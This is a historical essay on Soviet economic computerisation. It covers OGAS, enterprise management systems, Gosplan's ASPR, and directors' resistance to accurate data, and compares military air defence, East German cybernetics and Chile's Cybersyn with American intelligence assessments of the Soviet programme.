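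Glushkov and other specialists signed a complete draft of OGAS in December 1980. It described a service for existing ministries rather than the new way of managing the economy proposed earlier. Glushkov died in January 1982. In June 1987 a new law replaced enterprises' compulsory targets with state orders for part of their output and let them draw up their own plans, which removed much of the need for a central calculation. By then Western offices were adopting personal computers, and the design was obsolete. The government abandoned OGAS with 21 of the 200 shared centres built.

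## What did the computers that were installed change?

After 1970 the state paid for thousands of separate computer systems instead of Glushkov's single network. Soviet officials called each one an ASU, an "automated management system", and used the name for anything from a payroll program to a ministry's data centre. An ASUP handled an enterprise's supplies, production, accounts and planning, and an ASUTP controlled a physical process, such as pumping oil. V. A. Kitov (2019), in *The First Soviet Scientific Papers on Management Information Systems in the RVCM*, estimates that about 700,000 people worked on ASUs in the 1960s and 1970s, from economists and programmers to data-entry clerks.

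The most detailed account of the results is the CIA contractor's 1987 study. The contractor relied largely on Soviet journals, textbooks and newspapers, where specialists were complaining quite freely about computers by the mid-1980s. The official figures for economic benefits are less trustworthy, and the contractor warns that some were deliberately distorted.

### What the money bought

The state expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing between 1966 and 1985, most of it on ASUs. By the end of 1985 official statistics listed 3,672 ASUPs, 4,651 process-control systems and 339 ministry-level systems. By that count, 8.4 per cent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had an ASUP, but the true share was probably a little lower because the total included systems for regional bodies and some that barely worked. About a third of enterprises with more than 500 workers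 had an ASUP.

Most of the others used adding machines or sent their papers to the statistical agency, TsSU. The agency served about 91,000 organisations, and in 1982 it used computers to process only 13 per cent of the information they sent.

Factories that had an ASUP used it mostly for clerical work. In the 1970s accounting made up 40 to 50 per cent of the calculations and planning about 40 per cent. The designers had hoped for optimisation, in which a computer searches many possible plans for the best one, but few factories used it. Specialists wrote 22 optimising models for the construction industry, and a decade later only two had been put to practical use.

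Soviet officials nevertheless reported large savings. Seligman, in *The Great Soviet Computer Screw-Up* (Fortune, 1985), gives the official figures, which look poor beside the CIA contractor's figures for spending:

| Period | Spending on ASUs (billion roubles) | Official savings (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 1 | 0.68 (from 1965) |
| 1971–75 | 3–5 | 2 |
| 1976–80 | 6 | 3.8 (forecast) |

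A system keeps saving money after the year it is bought, so the gap does not prove a loss. The savings figures are more doubtful than the spending figures. Seligman reports that William McHenry and Seymour Goodman, who studied Soviet computing at the University of Arizona, thought the savings were largely fictitious. Computer managers in many sectors earned bonuses for the number of "tasks" and "subsystems" they had running, so they installed many small programs that did not work together. The CIA's contractor cites McHenry throughout, so the American accounts are not independent of one another.

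### How directors protected their figures

Directors padded their requests for materials, and an ASUP made padding harder to hide. The system calculated each request by multiplying the planned output by a "norm", the amount of a material needed per unit. If a radio factory planned to make 100,000 sets and each took half a kilogram of steel, the accurate request was 50 tons. A director who wanted 60 could enter a false norm of 0.6 kilograms, but other calculations used the same norm, so the error would spread through them or conflict with accurate figures elsewhere. The director could instead change only the printed total, but an inspector could expose that with one multiplication.

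Under the paper system, directors caught by inspectors could sometimes blame "calculating errors". The CIA's contractor expected this excuse to work less well for a factory with a computer, which gave directors one reason to prefer manual accounts. Manual accounts also made it nearly impossible for superiors to ask unexpected questions, because clerks would have taken too long to work out the answers.

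The safest computer system for managers was one that could not compare its own figures. Early ASUPs kept a separate file for each function, so a factory could replace some clerks even though its stock and wage records still disagreed. In a fully connected system, Seligman explains, a manager who overstated production to meet the plan would also have had to overstate sales, and would then have been responsible for revenue that did not exist. Managers also had to pay workers left idle by material shortages, which a program comparing wages with output would have shown. Most ASUPs printed plain lists of quantities, much like the old paper reports.

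For the same reason, few factories put sensors on the shop floor. The contractor attributes this partly to the failures of the instrument industry and partly to a lack of demand. Directors sometimes counted next month's output towards this month's plan, and their superiors, who had their own plans to fulfil, also had an interest in the plan appearing fulfilled. Continuous readings from the machines would have exposed the practice and left a director "naked before his critics".

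Planners had projected 1,000 to 1,500 users for each shared computing centre, but the centres averaged about 30 subscribers. The equipment was too weak to serve many more. Until at least 1981, an enterprise also had to pay for outside computing from its administrative budget, which it had to reduce under the plan. Directors were also careful about where they stored their data, since TsSU could use data held at its centres for other purposes.

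The historian Gribov (2026) concludes in *Автоматизация производства и управления в СССР в 1960–1980-е гг* (Automation of Production and Management in the USSR in the 1960s–1980s) that some directors also deliberately delayed installing ASUs because they feared exposure of the irregular methods they used to meet their plans. The article covers oil and gas and draws on Party archives in Saratov, so it gives the American accounts some support from different evidence.

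### What ministries did with accurate figures

Directors who used their computers honestly often gained little from it. The radio factory in Barnaul, in Siberia, had one of the best-known ASUPs in the country. The system's designers, at the Academy of Sciences' computer centre in Novosibirsk, gave workers incentives to enter accurate data. Soviet publications credited optimal planning with a 7 per cent rise in the factory's output. But the ministry kept cutting the factory's requests for materials, even when accurate computer reports supported them.

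The ministry did not accept printouts as proof because its officials could not easily tell an honest one from a padded one, and any director with a computer could then have submitted padded ones. Other ministries insisted on plans that a computer had shown to be impossible. In the oil industry, the ministry had to divide its targets among its enterprises even though none of them could meet its share.

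In 1967 Glushkov and his colleagues installed the country's first computer system for a factory with mass production, at the television plant in Lvov. The plant later had a computerised system for monitoring production, which was meant to time supplies to the minute and reduce the working time lost to shortages. But the state planned deliveries to the plant only to within three to four months, and the losses barely changed.

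Soviet factories had to request metals 125 days before the year began and other materials 45 days before, but most received orders for their own output only about a month before. Computers therefore calculated material needs by multiplying precise norms by guesses about output. If materials then arrived late, a computer could quickly work out a new schedule, but the official targets stayed the same. Oil workers ignored the optimal schedules specialists had calculated for them because their bonuses depended on the official ones.

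The same conflict arose over steel pipes. A research institute calculated how to make pipes with less metal, but this worsened the tube works' results on the official measures, which rewarded weight. Gosplan found the plan unacceptable, and customers did not want it because it left out the mix of pipes they needed. A Soviet specialist quoted by the contractor said that the country had a real planning mechanism and an official one, and that designers built ASUs for the official one.

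Optimisation worked better when the people carrying out a plan had some say in it. The fishing ministry let trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 per cent better than traditional ones, though 7 to 8 per cent worse than the best the computer could find.

### Incentives and hardware

There is strong evidence that the hardware was poor. The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. In 1985 the radio ministry serviced fewer than 40 per cent of the computers it had made, the instrument ministry fewer than 12 per cent, and the electronics ministry none. The rules allowed factories to send data over the ordinary telephone network for only nine minutes an hour, and about one character in a thousand might arrive wrong. Good software was scarce too. Soviet programmers had written more than 700,000 programs in ten years, but only a few hundred circulated nationally.

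Seligman gives examples from McHenry's dissertation. For years an official institute recommended aluminium false floors for computer rooms, but customers had to supply the aluminium, wait five years, and assemble the floors themselves from the raw sheets the manufacturer delivered. Some enterprises left their new computers in boxes in the snow for more than a year.

The CIA's contractor nonetheless judged that incentives mattered more. By the mid-1980s users no longer named hardware and software as their main worry. Many managers were more reluctant to accept an ASUP than they had been twenty years earlier, although the machines had improved. The clearest sign was that the country was short of computers yet used the ones it had less than half the time. In 1986 the head of a new state committee for computing said that mainframes ran for 11 hours each working day and did useful calculations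 for only three or four of those hours. The state judged computing centres by how many hours their machines ran, so the centres competed for customers and sometimes ran worthless jobs to fill the time.

The systems at Barnaul and Lvov support the contractor's view. They were among the best in the country, but obstacles outside the computer room limited them. In *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise*, McHenry and Goodman (1986) similarly concluded that information systems are inseparable from the social, economic and political systems around them.

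The argument is weaker for the nine enterprises in ten that had no ASUP. The contractor acknowledges that many of their directors had never had to decide whether to put honest data into one. The contractor also thought that equipment was the main obstacle to connecting factories' computers with those of their ministries. The two explanations also overlap, since the machines were unreliable partly because of how the planned economy divided responsibility. N. Moiseyev, deputy director of the Academy's computer centre, complained that computer makers passed customers' complaints to the plants that made the components, which passed them to suppliers in another ministry, until nobody was responsible.

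### Why process control did better

Process control is a partial test of the two explanations, because it depended on the same electronics industry but threatened managers less. Between 1981 and 1985 the state added about 520 process-control systems a year, compared with 180 ASUPs, and it planned more than 5,000 for the next five years.

Gribov describes what such systems did in oil and gas. By the end of 1975, 70 per cent of the oil fields in Western Siberia worked automatically, which freed about 1,000 workers and saved about 70 million roubles. In the Saratov region, the oil and gas association automated 84.2 per cent of its wells. Dispatchers on the national gas grid worked by hand and telephone until 1976, when they got a system that collected and displayed pipeline readings. Automation also reduced accidents, fires and oil spills.

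These figures need some caution. The Saratov figure comes from Party files, and Gribov takes the Siberian one from a 2017 article whose title is a question about why automation there "let down" its users. Oil and gas were also the state's highest priority and had first choice of its specialists, and by the early 1980s their managers had turned to imported equipment because Soviet machines could not handle the work. Priority and better hardware therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all, since process control also grew faster than management systems across the whole economy.

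The rest probably comes from the nature of the data. A pressure gauge gives the same reading whether or not the plant has met its plan. When a computer uses that reading to open a valve, no official loses authority. In most plants the reading also stayed inside the factory, so no ministry could use it to set a higher target.

In the late 1970s designers began to connect the two kinds of system, so that data from the machines would feed the factory's accounts and plans. The CIA's contractor expected managers to resist these combined systems even more than ordinary ASUPs. If a design program found the least metal that a part could use, and a planning program ordered exactly that amount, the factory would have no reserve when a delivery came late or a batch went wrong. Directors had accepted process control partly because it did not take away their reserves.

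### Gosplan's own computers

Gosplan computerised its own work through the Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPR), whose preliminary design dates from 1969. Two of its builders, V. V. Shcherbinkin and Ya. M. Urinson, described its core in a 1986 article, translated in the US government's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (JPRS, 1987). Work on the core began in 1981, Gosplan tried it out in 1983, and by 1986 it consisted of 258 calculations in 37 departments.

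The calculations followed the old method of material balances. A department responsible for one branch of industry worked out how much of its product the economy required, then the plant, labour, investment and materials needed to make it. Other departments compared supply with demand for each resource. Planners then used models of the whole economy to check whether the physical quantities agreed with the sums of money in the plan. All the departments used the same list of 218 industrial and 17 agricultural products, so that one department's results could go straight into another's calculations.

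Shcherbinkin and Urinson reported that Gosplan had used the system to draft its guidelines for 1986–90 and for the years up to 2000, and to prepare alternative versions of the five-year plan. The alternatives were a gain because planners who worked on paper had little chance to compare versions. Even a single large factory needed three to four months to recalculate its yearly plan by hand.

The system still left the hardest parts of planning to officials. Its list had only 218 industrial products, compared with about 10,000 goods in the old paper balances, so the products had to be broad groups, which hid shortages of particular types. The computer could balance supply against an estimate of need, but officials had to provide the estimate. The system's builders admitted that the ministries rarely studied the need for their products systematically, and that many of Gosplan's departments were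 not ready to do it either.

Officials could also disregard the results. The builders said they had not resolved who should make planning decisions, or whether those people would rely on the system's calculations or on other information. Staff often used the smaller machines to call up a table, change some of the figures and print it. Shcherbinkin and Urinson defended this practice because strict formulas covered only a limited number of planning tasks, mostly simple ones.

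*The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations* (2022) is harsher, blaming contradictions in Gosplan's theory and methods that put the project on the wrong course from the start. It judges ASPR against the promise to raise Soviet planning to a higher level. The system's builders made the smaller claim that it let planners do more calculations, with fewer mismatches between departments. That is plausible, even though they were describing their own work.

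### Old procedures, more reports

In another 1986 article in the JPRS volume, the economist V. I. Danilov-Danilyan described how the ambitions had shrunk. In the early 1970s most specialists had defined an ASU as a new system of economic management that would grow out of the old one. By 1986, he wrote, people had abandoned this idea in practice and usually meant a computing centre and its staff when they spoke of an ASU. He supported a proposal to rename such systems "automated management servicing systems". Designers had often given ASUs to organisations that had not asked for them, and he thought organisations would reject any such system that took a lot of effort to use. He also opposed merging all the systems, because that would reduce the independence of enterprises when official policy was to extend it.

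Computers let the ministries ask for more data. The volume of statistics collected rose by 70 per cent in 1976–80 and by another 60 per cent in 1981–85. The Minsk tractor plant, whose ASUP the Soviet press often praised, was sending out five times as much data as TsSU had approved. But the CIA's contractor found hardly any ministries with a real network connection to their enterprises' computers. Most data still travelled on paper, magnetic tape or teletype, and much of it on the standard report forms. Enterprise directors still chose what to report, and ministries still decided how much to cut from the directors' requests.

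## Where did central direction of computing work?

The Soviet armed forces had working computer networks throughout the years that civilian agencies spent redrafting Glushkov's proposed network, as Peters points out in the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016). This means that neither Soviet engineering nor the Soviet state was simply incapable of such a project. East Germany and Chile also tried to manage their economies with cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s, and their experience helps show which of Glushkov's difficulties were peculiar to the Soviet Union.

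### Air and missile defence

In January 1950 the Soviet state had two secret teams competing to build a large, fast computer for military calculations. The Academy of Sciences built one, the BESM, and a machine-building ministry built the other, the Strela. According to Nautilus, both teams had enormous resources. The state chose the Strela in 1954 and made seven, all for military work such as designing the hydrogen bomb, simulating nuclear strikes and planning missile defences. CEMI, the civilian planning institute, did not get its first computer until 1967.

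Computers in air defence did a job close to the one for which Wiener had developed his theory. *Red Helmsman* (Baker, 2011), a study of East German cybernetics, traces the field to Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Wiener tried to predict a bomber's path from its past positions and the physical limits on its manoeuvres, so that a gun could aim at where the bomber would be. He treated the gun and the aircraft as parts of one feedback system.

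The first Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, the S-25, worked on a similar principle. Ground radar tracked both the aircraft and the missile, ground equipment calculated how far the missile was off course, and a radio signal steered it back. The next radar reading showed whether the correction had worked. The military set up the S-25 in rings around Moscow from 1955, and factories made about 32,000 of its missiles in five years. The History of Computing (2020), a podcast, describes a wider network of radar sites, reaching as far as Leningrad, that Stalin ordered in the early 1950s.

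Priority did not guarantee results. The S-25 became ready for combat in June 1956, and the next month it failed to detect, track or intercept an American U-2 spy plane that flew over Moscow. But the government kept funding air defence with the same aim. In 1955 it had already ordered an automatic interception system, Uragan-1, to counter supersonic bombers, and in August 1956 it approved a test range for missile defence at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The first interceptor flew from there in 1958. A missile defence system for Moscow, the A-35, operated from 1972 until the 1990s.

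The A-35 missile defense system took about sixteen years, almost as long as officials spent redrafting OGAS, but the military ended up with a working installation. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets directly. Nobody ever fired missiles at Moscow, so it is unknown how well the system would have protected the city.

The Soviet military succeeded with separate computer systems that each had a definite job, but its officers were no better than civilian ministers at building a common system like the network Glushkov wanted. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* says that each type of weapon had its own specialised computers, which engineers programmed separately, so the systems were incompatible. It also calls the Defence Ministry the main culprit in the failure of OGAS, but that goes too far, since TsSU, Gosplan and the finance minister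 made the decisive cuts.

When the military did need to connect different weapons, it took a long time. In 1977, a commission on military industry ordered work on Polyana-D4, a command post that could direct several types of anti-aircraft missile. It entered service in 1986. Its designers called it an ASU, a term civilian officials also used for factory payroll programs.

### Why the military kept its network to itself

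In the mid-1960s economists at CEMI tried to persuade the Defence Ministry, which was building its own network, to open it to civilian use. The ministry refused, according to the memoirs of CEMI's director, Nikolai Fedorenko, which Gerovitch quotes in Baltic Worlds. It said that it was getting all the money it asked for while CEMI was getting none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money". Fedorenko was on the losing side and wrote decades later, so the wording may be his, but the refusal is consistent with the ministry's rejection of Kitov's similar proposal a few years earlier.

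The ministry had nothing to gain from sharing, which would also have tied its unquestioned budget to a civilian project that had to justify all its spending. CEMI had to build its own network of two computers. Its Ural-14B was so weak that the staff linked it to a better machine in Leningrad to run a few experimental simulations. The institute soon gave up on the national information system and concentrated on mathematical models of an optimal economy.

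The military had advantages besides money. The Defence Ministry ordered the air-defence systems, paid for them and used them, so it could settle disputes about what they should do. OGAS would have had to satisfy Gosplan, TsSU, the Finance Ministry, dozens of industrial ministries and thousands of enterprises. The aim of air defence was also narrow enough to test by checking whether a missile came close enough to destroy its target. Nobody could run a similar test on Glushkov's promise to manage the economy better.

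The data were also more reliable, because radar crews wanted to know where an enemy aircraft was, even if its pilot tried to hide, whereas industrial directors supplied figures that could be used against them. Finally, automatic interception took no power from any ministry. During the Second World War Soviet defenders had relied mostly on watching and listening for aircraft, and replacing lookouts with radar and computers strengthened the armed forces without letting another agency see into their affairs. Process control in oil and gas had some of the same advantages, which is one reason it did better than the management systems.

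### East Germany under Ulbricht

East Germany's economic trouble began with a shortage of workers. After the war the Soviet Union dismantled factories there and took the equipment as reparations, and many skilled workers later left for West Germany. In 1953 the government raised output quotas to make the remaining workers work harder. About 40,000 people demonstrated in East Berlin, and after the police and Soviet tanks put down the protest, the leaders were afraid to raise quotas again. The Berlin Wall stopped the emigration in August 1961 but did not end the crisis. Walter Ulbricht, the Communist leader, had been one of the fiercest opponents of reform in the Soviet bloc, but early in 1962 he began to discuss it.

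East German scientists had already laid the groundwork. In February 1961 the Academy of Sciences in Berlin set up a commission on cybernetics under Georg Klaus, a philosopher and Communist whom the Nazis had imprisoned in Dachau. Like the three Soviet authors of 1955, Klaus had to make an American science acceptable to Marxist officials. The main difficulty was Wiener's remark, which the Soviet authors had quoted, that information is neither matter nor energy. Official philosophy held that nothing existed apart from matter and its properties. Klaus answered that information was a property of matter's properties, which left the mathematics unchanged and let engineers use information theory without contradicting the Party. He also described revolution in cybernetic terms, as the collapse of a system that could no longer respond to the feedback of class struggle.

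The commission held several conferences, and members of the Party's Central Committee attended the last, in October 1962. Kolman, the philosopher who had defended cybernetics in Moscow and had since returned to Prague, now warned against calling every interaction "feedback". Johannes Rudolf, who directed an institute for economic planning, described the economy as a control loop in which accounts and statistics measured production, and laws, plan targets, wages, taxes and prices corrected it. When something such as a natural disaster disturbed the loop, the state had to change its targets or restore the conditions for meeting them. Rudolf did not explain how officials would know which to do.

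Baker finds two remedies in these discussions. One was to let people with specialised knowledge make more decisions on the spot while the centre only set targets, which was meant to reduce the need for computers. The other was to simulate the economy with large mathematical models, which required computers the country did not have. Herbert Luck, an economist who favoured simulation, told the conference that planners in the industrial centre of Rostock had one computer.

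Ulbricht's New Economic System, introduced in 1963, gave industrial managers more freedom and tried to reward quality as well as quantity. This threatened the older Party officials, who would have lost authority to factory managers and young specialists. One group of specialists had an economic modelling computer known as the "functionary guillotine". In 1970 the CIA reported that conservative Party members saw "cybernetic revisionism" as a danger to themselves and their ideology.

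The reforms slowed after a Party meeting in 1965. They weakened further after 1968, when Soviet-led forces ended the Prague Spring reform movement in Czechoslovakia and East German conservatives became more confident. That same year Ulbricht put electronics, chemicals and other favoured industries back under closer central direction and gave them very high targets. The industries missed the targets, and the government abandoned the policy in 1970. Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971 and suppressed cybernetics as a rival to Marxism, with the support of the Party's chief ideologist, Kurt Hager.

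Baker argues that this suppression hastened economic stagnation and played an important part in East Germany's eventual collapse. That is hard to accept without evidence that cybernetic methods had made the economy more efficient, and the missed targets of 1970 suggest they had not. Glushkov wanted OGAS to move information and decisions up to Moscow, while many East German reformers wanted to move decisions down to factories. Officials resisted in both countries, probably because both plans reduced their authority. Ulbricht gave cybernetics more consistent support than any Soviet leader gave OGAS, but the programme depended on him and did not survive his fall.

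### Chile's Project Cybersyn

In 1970 Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist who promised to change the economy while keeping elections and civil liberties. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other important companies, and it was struggling to run them. It divided management posts among the coalition parties without much regard to ability, and some workers would not listen to a manager from a rival party.

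In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the State Development Corporation (Corfo), which ran the takeovers, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to business management. Beer came to Chile that November, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*. Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), a translation of her 2006 English article, adds that Beer won Allende's approval at a meeting on 12 November. Allende wanted the system to be decentralised and open to workers' participation.

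Beer could use only one mainframe computer, so he could not have copied Glushkov's 20,000 linked centres. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. A telex machine sends typed messages over a communications line. Beer proposed putting these machines in nationalised firms and connecting them to the mainframe in Santiago.

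Engineers would visit each factory and chart how materials moved through it. They would then choose about five important quantities, such as raw materials used or the share of workers absent, and set a normal range for each. The factory would send its figures by telex once a day. The software, Cyberstride, used Bayesian statistics, a method that revises a forecast as each new figure arrives. This was used to try to classify unusual figures as one-offs, lasting jumps or the start of a trend.

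If the figure showed a real problem, the software would alert the factory's manager, who had a fixed time to solve it. If the manager failed, the alert would go to the committee for that industry, and then to Corfo's senior managers. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit left a factory alone for longer. Under Glushkov's plan, an official in Moscow could have looked up any factory's stocks at any time, whereas Beer wanted officials in Santiago to see only the problems that factories had failed to solve.

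The system did not work this way in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled in an interview with Medina that his office processed the factories' figures each afternoon and sent the results to Corfo without alerting the managers first. The software therefore ran without the rule that was supposed to protect a factory's independence.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners led a national strike against the government. Flores set up an emergency centre. The government extended the telex network beyond industry and used it as its main means of communication. About 2,000 messages a day reported which roads were open, where trucks were and which places needed fuel or materials. An official at Corfo recalled that the network had helped the government use about 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of the strike.

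The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. The telex network was probably not the only reason. Local groups of workers and residents also organised their own food distribution, and most of the testimony about the network comes from people who worked on it. Even so, the network was clearly useful. Afterwards Corfo used it to compile a daily report on production and transport for the president, from data only a few days old. Officials had previously waited about six months for such figures.

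The network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly. The economic simulator never got beyond the experimental stage. The team finished a prototype operations room with screens of factory data at the end of 1972, but nobody ever ran the economy from it. By May 1973 the project included 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms "to some degree", and these earned half of the sector's revenue. By another count, engineers had modelled and connected only about twenty factories, so most of the firms in the larger figure may have had little more than a telex machine.

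Factory managers showed little interest in Beer's ideas. The team sometimes offered a free telex machine to win a manager's help, and then had trouble getting the daily figures. An engineer modelling textile factories wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. They accepted the tools as a way to do their old jobs more efficiently. Engineers often ignored the workers, and most workers never heard of the system. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, employees did use the production figures to argue for bonuses, but the project's work there stopped when the manager who supported it left.

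After the strike, Flores decided the system could not solve Chile's larger problems, including runaway inflation, falling copper prices and a lack of foreign credit. In August 1973 truck owners struck again. The network could still show which roads were open but not stop opponents from attacking the trucks. On 8 September Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The armed forces overthrew him three days later, and he died in the palace. Officers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled the room.

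In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build such a system. He worried that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if a government adopted them without the changes in management that went with them. Benadof's account suggests that even Allende's government used the tools without one of the main safeguards.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Aim | Main customer | Political backing | Outcome |
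|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet air and missile defence | Find and intercept aircraft and missiles | Defence Ministry | Steady under successive leaders | Separate systems that stayed in service for decades |
| OGAS | Manage the whole economy | Many agencies with conflicting interests | Approval in principle, little protection from ministers | Never built as designed |
| East German cybernetics | Make planning more efficient | Party leadership | Strong under Ulbricht, withdrawn under Honecker | Partial reform, then suppression |
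| Cybersyn, industry | Manage nationalised firms | Corfo | Allende's support, with strong opposition outside government | Unfinished at the coup |
| Cybersyn, October 1972 | Keep essential goods moving | Emergency centre under Flores | Allende's support in a crisis | Helped the government survive |

The two uses of Cybersyn are the most instructive comparison because the country, the government and the telex machines were the same in both. Managers were slow to send production figures for a purpose they did not share. During the strike, people sent thousands of messages about roads and trucks, and the emergency centre could act on them at once. A driver who reported a blocked road benefited if the centre believed the report. This supports the idea that a state can direct computing well when one body wants a definite result, can soon see whether it has achieved it, and gets its information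 from people who have no reason to distort it.

The strike also changed people's motives, not just the task. Government supporters who feared a coup had an urgent reason to cooperate, and they might have reported production just as promptly if they had thought the government's survival depended on it. The Soviet armed forces had first claim on computers and engineers, so the kind of work they did cannot be the only reason for their success. But the state also spent more than 20 billion roubles on civilian computing without getting directors to report accurately or ministries to share their data.

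The type of government only partly explains where central direction worked. The authoritarian Soviet Union succeeded in air defence but failed with OGAS, while Chile's elected government had trouble with indifferent managers. Three countries are thin evidence for a general rule, and in each of them several things happened at once, so the causes are hard to separate. East Germany lost its reforming leader soon after it missed its economic targets, and a coup ended Chile's Cybersyn before it could be tested on managing industry in peacetime.

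## Why did American officials expect the programme to succeed?

While Soviet agencies were rewriting Glushkov's plan, some American officials feared that cybernetics would win the Cold War for Moscow. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. In August 1961, before the Party adopted its new Programme, the agency's research staff on communism reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". Gerovitch's article in Baltic Worlds traces these fears through White House papers, and the CIA has since released several of its own reports.

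### The briefing and the memo

On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, gave an informal talk at the house of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. The audience included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Ford described a growing Soviet commitment to a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy" for building communism, and his audience listened until news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

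Officials asked Ford for more even during the missile crisis. On 17 October he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He warned that the communist countries had a joint programme to use cybernetics to win the East-West conflict, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy for using it.

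Three days later Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole complexes of Soviet industries, and warned that if Americans went on neglecting the field, "we are finished". In November he raised the matter with President Kennedy, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to compare Soviet and American work in the field.

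### The panel's dissent

Wiesner had run the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor, so he had no prejudice against cybernetics. He recruited leading specialists, including the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and the economist Kenneth Arrow. They met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

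Arrow had already formed his opinion before the president asked. On 1 November 1962 he wrote to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser, that Soviet mathematical planning was only the operations research American corporations were already doing. The Soviets were collecting an enormous amount of data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. Arrow thought better intelligence would do more for economic policy than computers, which might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

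Wiesner called the idea of a "cybernetics gap" "ridiculous in the extreme", but he still paid for further research by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré who had sent him a manuscript predicting a "computer-gap" by the end of the decade. In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see for himself, and the only modern automated production plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

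In his 1991 memoir, Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence who also worked with the panel, described the CIA's report as a "fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, because American research in artificial intelligence would have had all the money it could use for years if the panel had called the Soviet project "genuinely dangerous". His account flatters the panel, but its members were the people best qualified to judge, and their verdict is more credible because some of them stood to gain from the opposite answer. American researchers got generous funding anyway when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began paying for large artificial intelligence projects in 1963.

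### What the CIA counted

Despite the panel's doubts, the CIA's cybernetics analysts sent a secret report to about a hundred people across the government in February 1964. They wrote that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an "automated economic information system", on a site already selected. The statement about the drawings may have been true, but a site and drawings did not mean that anyone had paid for a building. CEMI, the institute founded to design such a system, did not get its own building until the mid-1970s.

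In January 1965 the analysts expected the Soviets to link their computing centres region by region by 1967. The next major report, the CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), described a "Unified Information Network" as already under construction and destined to become the "nervous system" of the Soviet government. Its analysts counted 350 computing centres that might become nodes in the network, up from 240 a year before.

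The rise of 110 is less impressive than it looks. According to a footnote, it covers centres "built or identified" during 1965, so some may have been old ones that the analysts had only just noticed. Few of the 350 centres had more than one machine, and none belonged to a network. Organisations that had a computer rarely let outsiders use it. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968.

Elsewhere in the report, the CIA analysts wrote that the Soviets were at an "early stage" and would need several thousand more centres. They recognised the new BESM-6 computer as a real advance but expected industry to take years to make it widely available. Their mistake was about the government. Ministers had turned down Glushkov's design in July 1965, and a state commission rejected TsSU's replacement in the autumn of 1966, as the report went out.

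### How the same agency reached the opposite conclusion

On 25 November 1966, seven weeks after the cybernetics report, other CIA staff completed a briefing circulated as *Computers in the Soviet Economy* (1967). They wrote that a centrally controlled economy and the computer might seem "tailor-made for one another", but that the Soviet economy still depended more on the abacus and the hand calculator than on computers. About three million people did the paperwork with fewer than 500 outdated computers, and enterprise managers were "dragging their heels".

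The CIA's *Prospects for Computers in the Soviet Economy* (January 1967) cites a Soviet specialist's estimate that a network to run the whole economy would perform at least 10 quadrillion operations a year. By the CIA's calculation, this would take 14,000 machines at the average speed of the newest Soviet computers. That works out at about 23,000 operations a second for each machine, running day and night without breakdowns. The country had fewer than 500 computers in economic work, and Gosplan had not yet taken any major step towards computerising even routine tasks.

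The CIA economists also read the decree of March 1966 more closely. It provided for a system, run by TsSU, to collect and process information, and clearly did not provide for computers to direct the economy. The economists expected Soviet officials to spend the next decade on local uses that paid off sooner, and then to reconsider the larger idea. This is roughly what happened, except that the local uses did not pay off as expected. The economists did not foresee that ministries would refuse to share their figures. According to the November briefing, managers would become enthusiastic once they were taught the benefits, but the directors who later kept their accounts out of computers understood the machines well enough.

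The alarm persisted even after the calculations no longer supported it. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who commanded the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, warned in the March–April 1967 issue of Air University Review, an Air Force journal, that a "cybernated" command centre in Moscow might one day impose its system on Americans.

The economists' approach held up well. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories had made about 5,200 digital computers between 1955 and 1969, close to the number the Soviet census of January 1970 found in working order. Soviet factories made about 800 in 1970, compared with 16,000 made in the United States. Of the 1,220 installations the economists knew about, research institutes had 49 per cent and production organisations 26 per cent. The economists also noted that the Soviets had repeatedly asked Western firms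 for complete factories to make integrated circuits, which suggested that Soviet industry could not yet make enough of its own.

### Why the cybernetics analysts were wrong

Gerovitch argues that the analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The preface to the 1966 report supports him. It begins with the Party Congress of 1961, where, the CIA analysts wrote, the Party "decided" to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy, but the Congress had made no agency responsible for doing so. The analysts then recorded new institutes, journals, conferences and meetings of Berg's council. These were real, but they showed only that the science was growing, and they did not reduce the ministries' authority.

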